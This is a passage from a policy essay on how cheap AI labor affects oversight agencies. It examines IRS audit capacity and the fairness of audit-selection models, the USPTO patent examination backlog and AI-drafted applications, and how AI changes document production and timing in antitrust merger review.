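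Cheap AI labor could have sped up part of this, since a language model could have compared the 320 replies with the original returns in hours, and an agent could then have checked its conclusions. The IRS would have known months earlier which partnerships to pursue, but it would still have needed people to pursue them. It is also unclear how much tax was at stake, because a balance sheet can be wrong without any tax being due.

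The campaign may even have weakened deterrence. The letters warned that partnerships that didn't reply could be examined, but 163 of them didn't reply and weren't examined. TIGTA also thought this was unfair to the partnerships that had spent time and money replying.

### Less money and fewer examiners

Congress gave the IRS an extra $79.4 billion in 2022, much of it for enforcement, and later cut this to about $26 billion. With the original funding, the IRS expected to examine 1 percent of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets for tax year 2026, or about 4,700 returns. It now says it must reconsider that goal. Nearly half of the employees the partnership unit lost in 2025 were revenue agents, who conduct the examinations.

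The cuts appear to lose more revenue than they save. In the study by Hess and colleagues, the IRS recovered $20 for every dollar it spent examining complex partnerships. That is an average, and an additional examination may well bring in less, especially if the agency struggles to pick good cases. But even at a tenth of that return, an examination would bring in twice its cost.

More money doesn't produce examinations right away, though. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which covers an August report by the inspector general, gives these figures for recent fiscal years:

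| Fiscal year | Examination and collection staff at year-end | Partnership examinations started | Revenue from examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | 6,709 | $7.1 billion |
| 2024 | 27,217 | 2,285 | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 19,612 | 1,589 | $6.5 billion |

Most of the fall in partnership examinations came in 2024, even though staffing rose 35 percent that year. The inspector general blamed a reorganization, staff transfers and training delays, with the workforce cuts adding to the problem in 2025. So the bottleneck is trained examiners, whom an agency can't hire as quickly as it can buy software.

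The revenue column is harder to interpret, because an examination can take years to bring in money. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 percent in 2025, and that Treasury officials told Reuters it then rose by 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026. But 87 percent of the 2025 total came from collecting taxes that the IRS had already assessed, whereas most unpaid tax is tax that taxpayers never reported. The IRS estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022, of which $539 billion was unreported.

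Automation can work well for collecting assessed debts, where the amount a taxpayer owes has already been established. In February 2024 the IRS restarted several kinds of automatic notice that it had paused during and after the pandemic, and revenue from such notices rose by nearly 12 percent that fiscal year. The following year, one automated collection unit brought in 88 percent more per employee. The inspector general warned against concluding from this increase that automation matters more than staff numbers, because the restarted notices were still bringing in money and the calculation used the number of staff remaining at the end of the year, after many had left.

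### AI without people to run it

In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least some of the IRS's lost staff, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. But some of the departing staff had built and run the agency's AI. GAO found that the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. The team overseeing the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Another team, which developed trial projects, lost half its people and paused or suspended its support for 10 of 11 projects.

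The IRS's list of AI uses had grown from 10 in 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but 77 were still in development. Of the 43 meant to improve compliance or catch fraud, 18 were in operation. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model that ranks returns for audit, because the program might have no one left to do the audits. This is an example of the throughput limit in the model described earlier.

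In October 2026 the IRS's chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS," according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). The agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had barely changed since it cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI by then and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

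Cutting examiners can also make the software worse. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave the agency with less data on audit results, perhaps too little to train new models or to retrain old ones when a new tax law changes how people behave. If 1 percent of the partnerships that the IRS examines used a new scheme, the 6,709 examinations it started in 2023 would turn up about 67 examples, and the 1,589 it started in 2025 would turn up about 16. Sixteen may be too few to train a model to recognize the scheme, particularly if the partnerships carried it out in different ways.

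This threatens some models more than others. The software for large partnerships is *unsupervised*, meaning it looks for patterns in current returns without learning from past audits. A shortage of audits doesn't deprive the software of training data, but makes it harder to tell whether the model works. In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate way to show that any of the selection models TIGTA reviewed outperformed the methods they replaced. For one corporate model, in use since 2021, the IRS had no specific data on examination results.

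### Where machine learning has helped

Machine learning has done better with simpler returns. When the IRS considers auditing an individual, it must decide which items on the return to question. Employees used to do this by hand, and different employees chose different items from the same returns. The IRS now uses a model that estimates what each line should contain from the rest of the return. If a self-employed designer reports $80,000 in sales and $30,000 in travel costs, and the model estimates about $4,000 for travel, the travel line gets a high risk score. The examiner receives the three items with the highest scores and can ignore them or add others.

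The IRS compared this model with its employees in a controlled pilot before adopting it. It then moved 14 people from choosing items for examination to conducting examinations, which it estimates could add $26.1 million a year in assessed tax, or almost $1.9 million per person. This is the agency's own estimate, and taxpayers may not pay everything it assesses. Still, the result is roughly what optimists predict when an overseer uses the staff time AI saves to do more oversight. If the IRS had let those 14 people go, it would have saved their salaries but would not have gained the extra examinations.

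Choosing better cases to audit can also help, without adding staff. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian data on the tax returns and audits of sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name. Past audits reveal true income only for people whom officials thought worth auditing, so a model trained on those audits may have little information about others, including types of evader whom officials never suspect. Battaglini and colleagues developed a method that allows for this without requiring the tax authority to audit people at random.

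They estimate that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with the same number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 39 percent and the amount evaders actually pay back by 29 percent. Because payment rises less than detection, each euro of detected evasion would bring in about 7 percent less than before. That loss is modest, and the overall gain is large for a change that requires no extra audits. But a sole proprietor's return is much easier to examine than that of a partnership with 20 tiers of owners. The estimates also come from past records, so a live trial might show a smaller gain.

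A Norwegian experiment gives a further reason to audit more people. Researchers used randomly assigned audits to measure how being audited changed the deductions that wage earners claimed in later years. After counting this effect, they found that the tax administration's risk-score threshold for audits was far above the level that would bring in the most net revenue. The administration was therefore not auditing people whose scores from its software were high enough to make an audit worthwhile.

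Detected tax is harder to collect from large companies. According to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026), in fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 743 corporate examinations in which it recommended extra tax that the company did not accept. The disputed tax totaled about $8.74 billion, of which $7.37 billion came from 55 examinations of companies with at least $20 billion in assets. That is an average of about $134 million for each of the 55 and $2 million for each of the rest. A company with $134 million at stake can afford to dispute almost every point, and cheap AI labor should let it dispute even more. Morgan Lewis also reports that the number of corporate audits in progress has grown since 2020 while the number closed each year has fallen. If the IRS finds more errors without closing cases faster, the backlog will just grow.

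### Whom the software selects

Better detection can also move an agency's attention away from rich taxpayers. The IRS has tested a second model for choosing which individual returns to audit. In the pilot, the model brought in more money per hour of examination but also led to more audits that changed nothing. As of the 2025 report, the agency hadn't decided whether to use it.

Both results can be true at once. Say one method picks 100 returns and finds errors in 70 of them, worth $4,000 each. Another also picks 100 and finds errors in only 40, worth $12,000 each. The first collects $280,000 with a no-change rate of 30 percent, and the second collects $480,000 with a no-change rate of 60 percent. An agency that wanted a low no-change rate would choose the first method and collect $200,000 less.

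The choice of model also affects which taxpayers are audited. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a study conducted with the IRS and the Treasury, compared models that predict whether a taxpayer underpaid with models that predict by how much. It used data on individual taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, including random audits. When the models predicted only whether a taxpayer underpaid, more flexible machine-learning methods shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount shifted audits back toward high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue.

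Costs, however, favor auditing lower-income people. The IRS typically audits them by mail, which is cheap, while auditing a wealthy person may take an experienced examiner weeks. Suppose a mail audit costs $100 and recovers $1,500, and an audit of a rich taxpayer costs $5,000 and recovers $30,000. The mail audit returns $15 per dollar spent and the other returns $6, so an agency that ranked cases by return on spending would audit low-income taxpayers first. Black and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on return on investment can undermine fairness between income groups.

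AI could reverse this ranking or reinforce it. If it cut the cost of the complex audit to $1,500, that audit would return $20 for each dollar and move ahead of the mail audit. But if AI wrote the letters and read the replies, cutting the cost of a mail audit to $10, that audit would return $150 for each dollar. Mail audits are probably easier to automate because they tend to involve only a few items and standard documents. Recent figures already show a shift toward mail audits, although nobody has shown that AI is the reason. Taxgirl reports that the extra tax the IRS proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025. For field audits, in which an examiner works on the case in person, it fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025.

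The no-change rate has another drawback as a target. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it doesn't record race. An important reason is that, among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, it audits Black claimants more often than others. In the researchers' simulations, designing the selection algorithm to minimize the no-change rate tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, while selecting for the most underreported tax did not.

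An under-resourced IRS could appear to make progress by using AI to lower its no-change rate and raise its return on spending, even while it audited its wealthiest and best-advised taxpayers less than before.

### What taxpayers can do with AI

Taxpayers and their advisers can use the same technology for tax planning. If a custom tax plan costs $200,000, only someone who expects to save more than that will buy one. If AI lets an adviser produce it for $5,000, plans that were once worthwhile only for a few very rich families become worthwhile for many others. The IRS would then receive a larger number of complicated returns, even though each taxpayer would still file only one a year.

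An adviser with many clients could also build a rough copy of the IRS's anomaly-detection software and revise a return until nothing on it looked unusual. A $6 million deduction might attract attention on one line but not in smaller amounts spread over several. The IRS seems aware of the risk, since the published versions of the inspector general's reports leave out most of what goes into its models. Secrecy helps only until advisers can infer the rules from which clients get audited, so the agency has good reason to choose some audits at random. It should close simpler gaps first. For example, a partnership whose tax year ended late enough could miss the single run of the large-partnership model, which an adviser could work out without AI.

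The more interesting contest is over the law itself. Tax shelters often combine several rules that make sense individually. In a shelter known as Son of BOSS, which promoters sold to wealthy Americans around 2000, an investor might buy an option for $1,000,000 and sell a nearly identical one for $990,000, for a net cost of $10,000. The investor then put both into a partnership. The promoters claimed that the purchased option counted in full toward the cost of the partnership stake, and that the obligation under the sold option didn't reduce that cost because the investor might never have to pay it. On paper, the investor had paid $1,000,000 for a stake worth $10,000 and could deduct a $990,000 loss that never occurred.

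Courts mostly rejected the scheme, but the IRS first had to find the people who had used it. *Shelter Check* (2022), by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposes that the government develop AI to search tax law for such strategies, so that officials can block them before advisers sell them. Congress could run the tool on a bill before voting on it, when no taxpayer has yet arranged their affairs around a loophole in it.

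In earlier related work, *Detecting Tax Evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) simulated a population of partnership tax schemes and a population of audit policies, and let each adapt to the other over many rounds. Neither side won for good. When the audits got better at catching one kind of scheme, another kind spread, and the audits had to change again. The simulation covered a small part of tax law, but it suggests that a government would have to keep running a tool like Shelter Check for as long as advisers kept searching for new schemes.

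The government's great advantage is that it can change the rules for everyone at once. An examiner who defeats a shelter in one audit still has to find the next person who used it, whereas a new regulation can stop all of them. The government may not need the better model. Suppose the tax code contains 100 loopholes and the government's AI finds 80. If the government closes all 80, advisers whose model misses the same loopholes will find few of the remaining 20. An adviser with a different model might find 16, still far fewer than the 80 already closed.

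However, if officials close only 10 of the 80, advisers using the same model still have 70 to sell. Closing a loophole can require a new law, or a regulation that takes years to write and defend in court. Someone also has to decide whether each loophole is a mistake or a tax break Congress intended. Some known loopholes last for political reasons. Investment fund managers have long paid the lower capital gains rate on much of their pay under the carried interest rule. Congress has debated the rule for nearly two decades and narrowed it in 2017, but has never abolished it.

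## Patent examination: can reviewers keep up when applications are also cheap to write?

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) can't drop applications the way the IRS could drop all 345 partnerships that hadn't explained their balance sheets. If AI makes applications almost free to write, either the queue will grow or each application will get less attention.

### How an examiner refuses a patent

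A patent application has two main parts. The *specification* describes the invention, and the *claims* define what the applicant wants the right to stop others from doing. The examiner compares the claims with *prior art*, which is mostly earlier patents and publications. The process usually goes like this:

1. A supervisor assigns the application, normally at random, to an examiner in the right technical field.
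2. The examiner checks whether the law allows patents on this kind of invention and whether the specification explains it well enough.
3. The examiner searches for prior art and tests each claim against it.
4. The examiner sends a letter, the *first office action*, which accepts or rejects the claims and gives reasons.
5. The applicant amends the claims or disputes the rejection, and the examiner then allows the patent or issues a final rejection, after which the applicant can still pay to continue.

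The third step takes the most judgment. Suppose an application claims an umbrella with a lamp in its handle. If an earlier patent describes the same umbrella, that one document is enough to show the claim isn't new. But if one patent describes an umbrella with a hollow handle and another describes a walking stick with a lamp inside, the examiner has to explain why combining them would have been obvious to a skilled person in order to reject the claim.

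Frakes and Wasserman report in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that an examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on all of this. An examiner who finds no reason to refuse in the time available is supposed to grant the patent. Granting is also quicker, because an examiner has to write out and defend a rejection but hardly has to explain an allowance. A shortage of time should therefore lead examiners to grant too many patents.

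### What examiners do with less time

Frakes and Wasserman tested this by following examiners through their careers, using data on more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. The office allows examiners about 10 to 15 percent less time per application each time they move up a pay grade, so someone who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 ends up with roughly half as much. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so an examiner's cases shouldn't get better just because the examiner was promoted. Examiners also gain experience as they move up, but they weren't all promoted on the same schedule, and some promotions came without any cut in time. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore separate the effect of time from the effect of experience.

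As examiners' time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, so an examiner who had granted 67 applications in 100 would grant 77 to 86. Examiners also searched less and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take the most time. The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who got US patents from these busier examiners were less likely to also get patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

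IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the same researchers, in later work on 1.4 million applications, estimated that doubling examiners' time would reduce the grant rate by 19 percentage points. The argument depends on examiners usually reaching the right answer when they have enough time, and some of the extra refusals would probably be mistakes.

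These findings imply that AI could improve decisions simply by saving examiners time, but the office has to choose how to use the saved hours. If AI takes over 4 of the 19 hours allowed per application, the office can leave those hours with the examiner, who can search more thoroughly, or it can cut the allowance to 15 hours and have each examiner handle 27 percent more applications.

So far the office has mostly chosen speed. It has required examiners to review more applications and reduced their training while expanding its AI search tools, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026. According to a review of 2025 on Mondaq, the office also cut examination time by 25 percent for applications in the Patent Prosecution Highway, a faster route for claims that another country's office has already accepted. If time matters as much as Frakes and Wasserman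 found, a cut of that size would normally raise the grant rate by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points. The effect should be smaller here because the examiner can build on the other office's work.

*The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) counted about 325,800 utility patents (the ordinary kind, for how something works) in 2025 and 325,600 in 2024, and found allowance rates almost unchanged over two years. AI and the pressure to work faster may each have had little effect, or their effects may have roughly canceled out.

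### Search tools for examiners and applicants

Examiners have had an AI tool called Similarity Search since at least 2022, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*. It uses the text of a specification to find related patent documents, so it can turn up documents that a keyword search would miss. For design patents, which protect how a product looks, the USPTO introduced an image-search tool called DesignVision. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that examiners can search with up to seven images at once, choose how much weight to give them, and search more than 80 registers worldwide.

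A third tool, SCOUT, is also for internal use. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, a law firm's guide for applicants, warns that an examiner using SCOUT might write a rejection that looks reasonable but rests on a misunderstanding of the invention or the prior art. The applicant would then have to pay a lawyer to explain the mistake, and the examiner would have to spend time on the reply.

Examiners used one of the AI tools almost 850,000 times in the year to February 2025, according to an official quoted in Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025). That figure doesn't show how often the tool found something useful.

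Under the Automated Search Pilot, which began in October 2025, the office sends the applicant up to ten search results before an examiner starts work. Software uses the application's text and technical classification to search US and foreign patent documents, and ranks what it finds. The applicant doesn't have to reply, but can narrow the claims, postpone the examination or withdraw.

By mid-April 2026 the office had received only 169 requests for a pilot with 3,200 places, and had granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The office had already waived the $450 fee, and it then extended the deadline to June. It doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the pilot.

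The complaints about relevance are anecdotal and can't show how well the software works on average. An anonymous commenter on IPWatchdog's article, who claimed to be a patent attorney in the pilot, wrote that three of the ten documents were at best slightly relevant and that the other seven "missed the mark by miles." Another claimed that examiners had repeatedly told managers that the office's AI search was ineffective. The pilot tests the office's own software, which may be well behind the best models of late 2026.

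A different AI tool at the same office has had a smoother start. It sorts trademark applications into standard classes, a job that used to take several months, and staff review its output. IPWatchdog attributes the difference to classification having clear inputs and answers that people can verify, whereas a prior art search requires judgment about what a claim covers. If so, AI should help examiners more with claims that one earlier document fully describes than with obviousness, where they have to argue for combining earlier documents.

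Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reports that the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, said in October that AI agents could shorten review to one year. The USPTO also planned small trials in which AI would summarize inventions and match claims to the documents cited against them. Schindler promised not to expand these trials without clear evidence of better quality, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer. The firm lists measures including time saved, the clarity of first office actions, the number of requests for continued examination and examiners' satisfaction.

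None of those measures shows whether examiners refused the right applications. A tool that led examiners to grant more bad patents could do well on all of them, since applicants who get the patent they want don't ask for more examination. A better test would be to give a random sample of the applications to a second team with plenty of time and compare the decisions.

### A shorter queue and a longer wait

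The office's backlog is the applications still waiting for a first office action. These figures come from the USPTO's financial report for 2025, a USPTO press release (2026), GAO, Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025) and *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), by a former director of the office.

| Date | Applications awaiting a first action |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 522,149 |
| 2020 | 576,103 |
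| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| September 2025 | 788,229 |
| April 2026 | 776,995 |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 |

The backlog is shrinking. In April 2026 the office announced that it was issuing first actions faster than new applications were arriving, for the first time in nearly a decade. Kappos notes that the average wait for a first action fell from 22.6 months in fiscal 2025 to 20.8 months in the first ten months of fiscal 2026.

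The office wants to bring the backlog below 599,000 applications. If the backlog keeps shrinking by about 4,300 a month, the average since January 2025, the office would get there around August 2029. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and was still at that level in August 2026. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that heavier workloads might keep the rate high.

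Meanwhile, the average wait for a final decision grew by 11 percent between January 2025 and August 2026. One reason may be that some applications come back for continued examination, which the official backlog figure leaves out. If examiners issue 1,000 additional first actions and 300 of those applicants later ask for continued examination, the official backlog falls by 1,000, but 300 cases join a separate queue. A shrinking backlog therefore overstates how well examiners are keeping up. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have "ballooned," partly because the office has been getting through new applications faster.

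### Has AI brought a flood of applications?

AI can write patent applications. At a conference in October 2026, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-drafted applications to human-drafted ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Schick (2026), in *How AI Drafting Should Transform Patent Filing Strategies*, explains that drafting used to take tens of hours of an attorney's time, which limited what companies filed. If that limit disappears, companies will probably file more, but this is a prediction.

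Overall application counts show no such rise so far. US applications fell by 9 percent in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to the data company IFI CLAIMS (2026). Patent databases usually count an application when the office publishes it, typically 18 months after the first filing, so the figure may mostly reflect applications written in 2023 and early 2024. Still, a big surge since then seems unlikely, because the backlog kept shrinking while examiners left.

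Europe looks similar. Managing IP's *Is AI creating a bottleneck in the biotechnological and pharma fields?* found no significant increase in total applications to the European Patent Office between 2020 and 2025, though a surge in a single field could be too small to show in the total.

In Australia, people without an attorney filed 174 percent more provisional applications in the first ten months of 2025 than the average for the previous five years, according to Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025). AI is probably the cause, as Patentology suggests, but this is unproven. A provisional application only reserves a priority date. The patent office doesn't examine it, and the inventor normally has a year to follow up with a full application. The rise will therefore burden examiners only if many of these inventors file full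 applications.

The Australian surge resembles the growth in US lawsuits by people without lawyers. In both cases the extra filings seem to come from individuals who previously couldn't afford to prepare them, while large companies, which could, have not obviously changed how much they file. Large companies might still benefit indirectly, because examiners with longer queues have less time to question each application.

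Applications have also become longer, but this started long before AI could write them. Patently-O's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026) examined 7.6 million applications published between 2005 and early 2025. The average specification grew from about 7,600 words to over 13,000, while the average number of claims fell. Most of these applications would have been filed by mid-2023, too early for AI drafting to explain much of the growth.

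The extra 5,400 words would take about 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and perhaps an hour and a half at a quarter of that speed, a modest part of the 19 hours. A longer specification also gives the applicant more fallback positions if the examiner rejects the first set of claims, because US law doesn't allow applicants to add new material to it later. An applicant who uses AI to describe a hundred variations of an invention can claim any of them instead, and the examiner may have to search again each time.

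AI could also add to the material examiners have to search. Anyone can publish machine-written descriptions of possible inventions to stop others from patenting them. In principle this helps the office by creating more grounds for refusal, but a mass of vague descriptions would make the useful documents harder to find. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this material examiners already encounter.

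### Complaints that regulators have to answer

This problem seems to be further along at the bodies that license and discipline professionals. *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* (Etherington, 2026), a June article for a British law firm, reports that several of these regulators are receiving many more long, sophisticated submissions written with AI. Someone who gets a letter from a regulator can send back pages of legal argument within minutes, but the regulator's staff must still consider it fairly and give reasons for their decision. They also need time to check the submissions, some of which cite laws inaccurately or refer to cases that don't exist.

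Etherington's account is a lawyer's summary without counts, so it's weaker evidence than the Australian figures. But it describes work that people are already having to answer. It also shows that an overseer can be overloaded even if the number of cases doesn't rise, because each case can involve more rounds of argument. A patent office would therefore need to track replies and requests for continued examination as closely as new applications.

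The regulators also have more freedom than a patent examiner. Etherington advises them to identify the main issues and answer only the points that matter to the decision, since the law doesn't require a reply to everything. An examiner can skim much of a long specification but has to deal with every claim the applicant pursues.

### Charging for claims and warning applicants early

The USPTO already charges extra for each claim after the twentieth, but it charges nothing extra for a specification's length until it is very long. Specifications have grown longer, while the number of claims has fallen. Court decisions and changes in technology may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that applicants respond to fees. Charging per claim also targets the right thing, because examiners have to search the prior art for each claim and argue about it.

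The patent office pays for itself entirely from fees, and Wasserman told a Senate committee that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. The office makes up most of the difference with fees that people pay only if they receive a patent. Suppose an examination costs $5,000 and the applicant pays $2,000 in advance. The office can recover the other $3,000 from that applicant's later fees only if it grants the patent. A flood of weak applications would therefore strain the office's budget most if it refused them, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

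Higher upfront fees would reduce this pressure and discourage careless filing, but they would also deter some inventors with good ideas and little money. The office gives small applicants a discount, but people filing without an attorney, the group behind the Australian surge, would often qualify for it too, which would weaken the effect of higher fees on them. AI drafting could also change a great deal before new fees take effect. Kappos says the full process generally takes about two years, and that the office has used its power to set fees seven times in 15 years.

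Frakes and Wasserman have proposed a new fee structure, more time for examiners, and a limit on how often applicants can file again for the same invention. The limit would help against AI-written arguments because it would stop applicants from wearing an examiner down with further rounds. But an inventor whose examiner made a mistake would also have fewer chances to get the mistake corrected, and would have to appeal.

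Etherington suggests page limits and standard forms for submissions to regulators. Page limits suit patents less well, because in return for a patent, the inventor has to explain the invention fully enough for others to make it. Limiting the claims avoids this problem. According to Mondaq, the USPTO began a pilot in October 2025 that offers faster examination to applicants who submit a simpler set of claims. Applicants can choose whether the speed is worth the restriction.

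Sending applicants search results before examination could save the most work, because an applicant who withdraws early saves the examiner all 19 hours. If good search results persuaded 5 percent of the applicants in the August backlog to withdraw, the backlog would shrink by about 38,000 applications, as many as the office has recently cleared in almost nine months. But the current pilot is voluntary, and applicants who suspect that their invention isn't new have little reason to sign up. It also excludes continuing applications, so it can't reduce repeat filings for inventions that the office has already examined. Sending the results to every new applicant would reach those who wouldn't volunteer, and could persuade some to withdraw if the documents were relevant enough for them to take seriously.

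## Antitrust: who pays, who waits and who adapts

Merging companies pay a fee for their review, much as patent applicants do. But merging companies may close their deal if the agency runs out of time, while a patent applicant with a slow examiner has to keep waiting. Merger review is therefore a good case for studying how much the gains from cheap AI labor depend on procedure and how much they depend on who has the better software.

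### From filing to lawsuit

Two US agencies share the work, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, which takes its name from the 1976 law behind the system, describes these steps:

1. The buyer and the seller each file a form about the deal and their businesses.
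2. They wait, usually for 30 days. If the deal looks worrying, the two agencies agree on which of them will investigate.
3. That agency either lets the deal go or issues a second request for documents and data.
4. The companies search their files, hand over what they find and certify that they have substantially complied.
5. The agency typically has another 30 days. It can sue, settle (often by having the companies sell part of the business) or do nothing, in which case they may close.

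Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025. The agencies issued 41 second requests, took action against 18 deals and started contested lawsuits over five. An agency that misses the deadline can still sue later, but courts have often been unwilling to undo a finished merger.

The companies pay for the search, their lawyers and the costs of delay. The agency pays to process, store and read the documents it receives, and for experts and a trial if it sues. The companies also help fund the agency through filing fees, which range from $35,000 to $2.46 million in 2026. According to the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, the Antitrust Division's half of the fees in fiscal 2025 exceeded its budget by $49.2 million, which it could not spend without new legislation. At the division's average cost of about $315,000 per position, the excess would have paid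 for roughly 150 more people for a year.

### Faster compliance, less time to read

A second request can cover the files of hundreds of people. *Calling the AI Witness in Second Requests and Merger Clearance* describes reviews of millions of documents. Sean McDermott, who wrote it, works at FTI Technology, which sells help with these reviews. Companies have long used technology-assisted review (TAR) to find the relevant documents, and language models can now do much of the reading that this left to lawyers, as one did with opioid-industry documents in the Redgrave test.

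Merging companies value speed because financing can expire and buyers can lose patience. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) cites Verisk, a data company that dropped its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the contract's deadline. The association represents small technology firms, many of which hope to be bought, so it has an interest in quick approvals. Still, the example shows that a slow agency can sometimes stop a deal without proving anything.

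Faster compliance can also hurt the agency, even if it receives the same documents. Suppose two companies need five months to produce 2 million documents and hand them over in equal monthly batches. The agency can read each batch as it arrives and has 30 days after the last one, so it has about six months. If AI lets the companies finish in one month, the agency has two months and must read three times as fast. If its own AI triples its reading speed, that only offsets the lost time. If the companies hold everything until the last day, the agency must read six times as fast.

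In a May 2026 speech, *Shirley Temple Antitrust*, the division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, complained that companies dump documents at the last minute, which "wastes our time managing the clock." He said this raises questions about the legitimacy of their arguments. But an agency with weak evidence can't win in court by pointing out that the evidence came late.

The division often needs several weeks to process a delivery before its lawyers can open the files, and its leaders meet regularly to decide which deliveries to load next. If loading takes three weeks, the lawyers have nine of the 30 days left. A language model could help them get far more done in those nine days, but it can't read files that haven't been loaded. The division also reports that manual processes take up to half of staff time on basic tasks. These statements come from a budget request, which gives the division a reason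 to stress its difficulties. If they are accurate, though, better storage and processing might help the division more than a better model.

Reading quickly also doesn't help if the companies have left something out. Amedisys, a home health company that agreed to a $3.3 billion takeover, paid $1.1 million, about 0.03 percent of the takeover price, for falsely certifying that it had fully answered the division's document requests. The division has also accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in merger filings. That case was still pending in the spring of 2026, and the maximum penalty is more than $650 million, enough to worry even a large buyer.

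AI also makes documents harder to interpret. Agencies rely heavily on what executives wrote to each other before lawyers were involved. McDermott points out that an AI summary of a meeting might call a rival "dominant" when nobody at the meeting thought so, and an investigator could take it for an admission. A bland AI draft could also hide what an executive thought. To tell whether the wording reflects people's views, the agency may have to read the prompts and logs as well as the document.

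### Bargaining over the clock

An agency can get more time by negotiating a *timing agreement*, in which the companies promise not to close the merger for a set period after they comply. In return, the agency may limit the number of people whose files they must search or the number of witnesses it questions. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* reports that these negotiations had become so burdensome that more companies were complying without an agreement, which left the agencies only the statutory 30 days. The firm advises merging companies and gives no count, so it is hard to know how common this was.

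In July 2026, the Justice Department announced that it was returning to the narrower requests it had used before the Biden administration. Under its new model agreement, the department names the people, topics and data that matter most, and the companies produce those first. Once both companies certify that this first set is complete, the department has 21 days to offer a meeting and another 14 to decide whether to close the case, narrow the request or insist on full compliance.

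If the division insists on full compliance, the companies promise not to close the deal for 60 days afterwards, compared with 90 in the previous model agreement. They also hand over the documents that need no privilege review at least 30 days before they certify compliance. The division therefore has about 90 days with most of the material, three times what the statute guarantees. If it sues, the companies can't close the deal until ten days after the court's final judgment.

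The agreement also requires companies to describe how they will search before they produce anything. The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case had trouble getting comparable information about search quality. An antitrust agency has a better chance of getting it because it can offer something in return.

Cheap AI labor could make that offer less attractive. Suppose full compliance costs two companies $5 million, a narrower request costs them $2 million, and each extra month of waiting costs them $1 million. They should accept an extra month in exchange for the narrower request, which saves them $3 million. If AI cuts both compliance bills by 80 percent, the narrower request saves only $600,000, less than the cost of the extra month, so they do better by complying in full and starting the 30-day clock. The agency then gets more documents and less time to review them. Companies might still sign to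 stay on good terms with the agency or to avoid a lawsuit, but the agency would have lost one of its main sources of leverage. Congress could solve this by lengthening the waiting period for very large productions, whether or not the companies agreed.

### The form that took three times as long

In February 2025 the agencies also introduced an expanded merger form, which asked companies for more information upfront about their structure, the deal and the markets in which they compete. The App Association cites the FTC's estimate that the average form would take 105 hours to complete, up from 37. With 3,851 filings, as in fiscal 2025, the extra 68 hours per form would total about 260,000 hours a year. Most of that work would be for harmless deals, since only about 2 percent of deals lead to a second request.

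Ohm expects AI to almost eliminate hours like these. Law360's *Legal Teams Turn To AI To Save Time On New Antitrust Regs* describes lawyers using generative AI to get through the documents faster. However, the claims about time saved come from companies that sell the tools, and the tools can produce false information. If AI cut the work by two-thirds, the new form would take 35 hours, slightly less than the old one took without AI.

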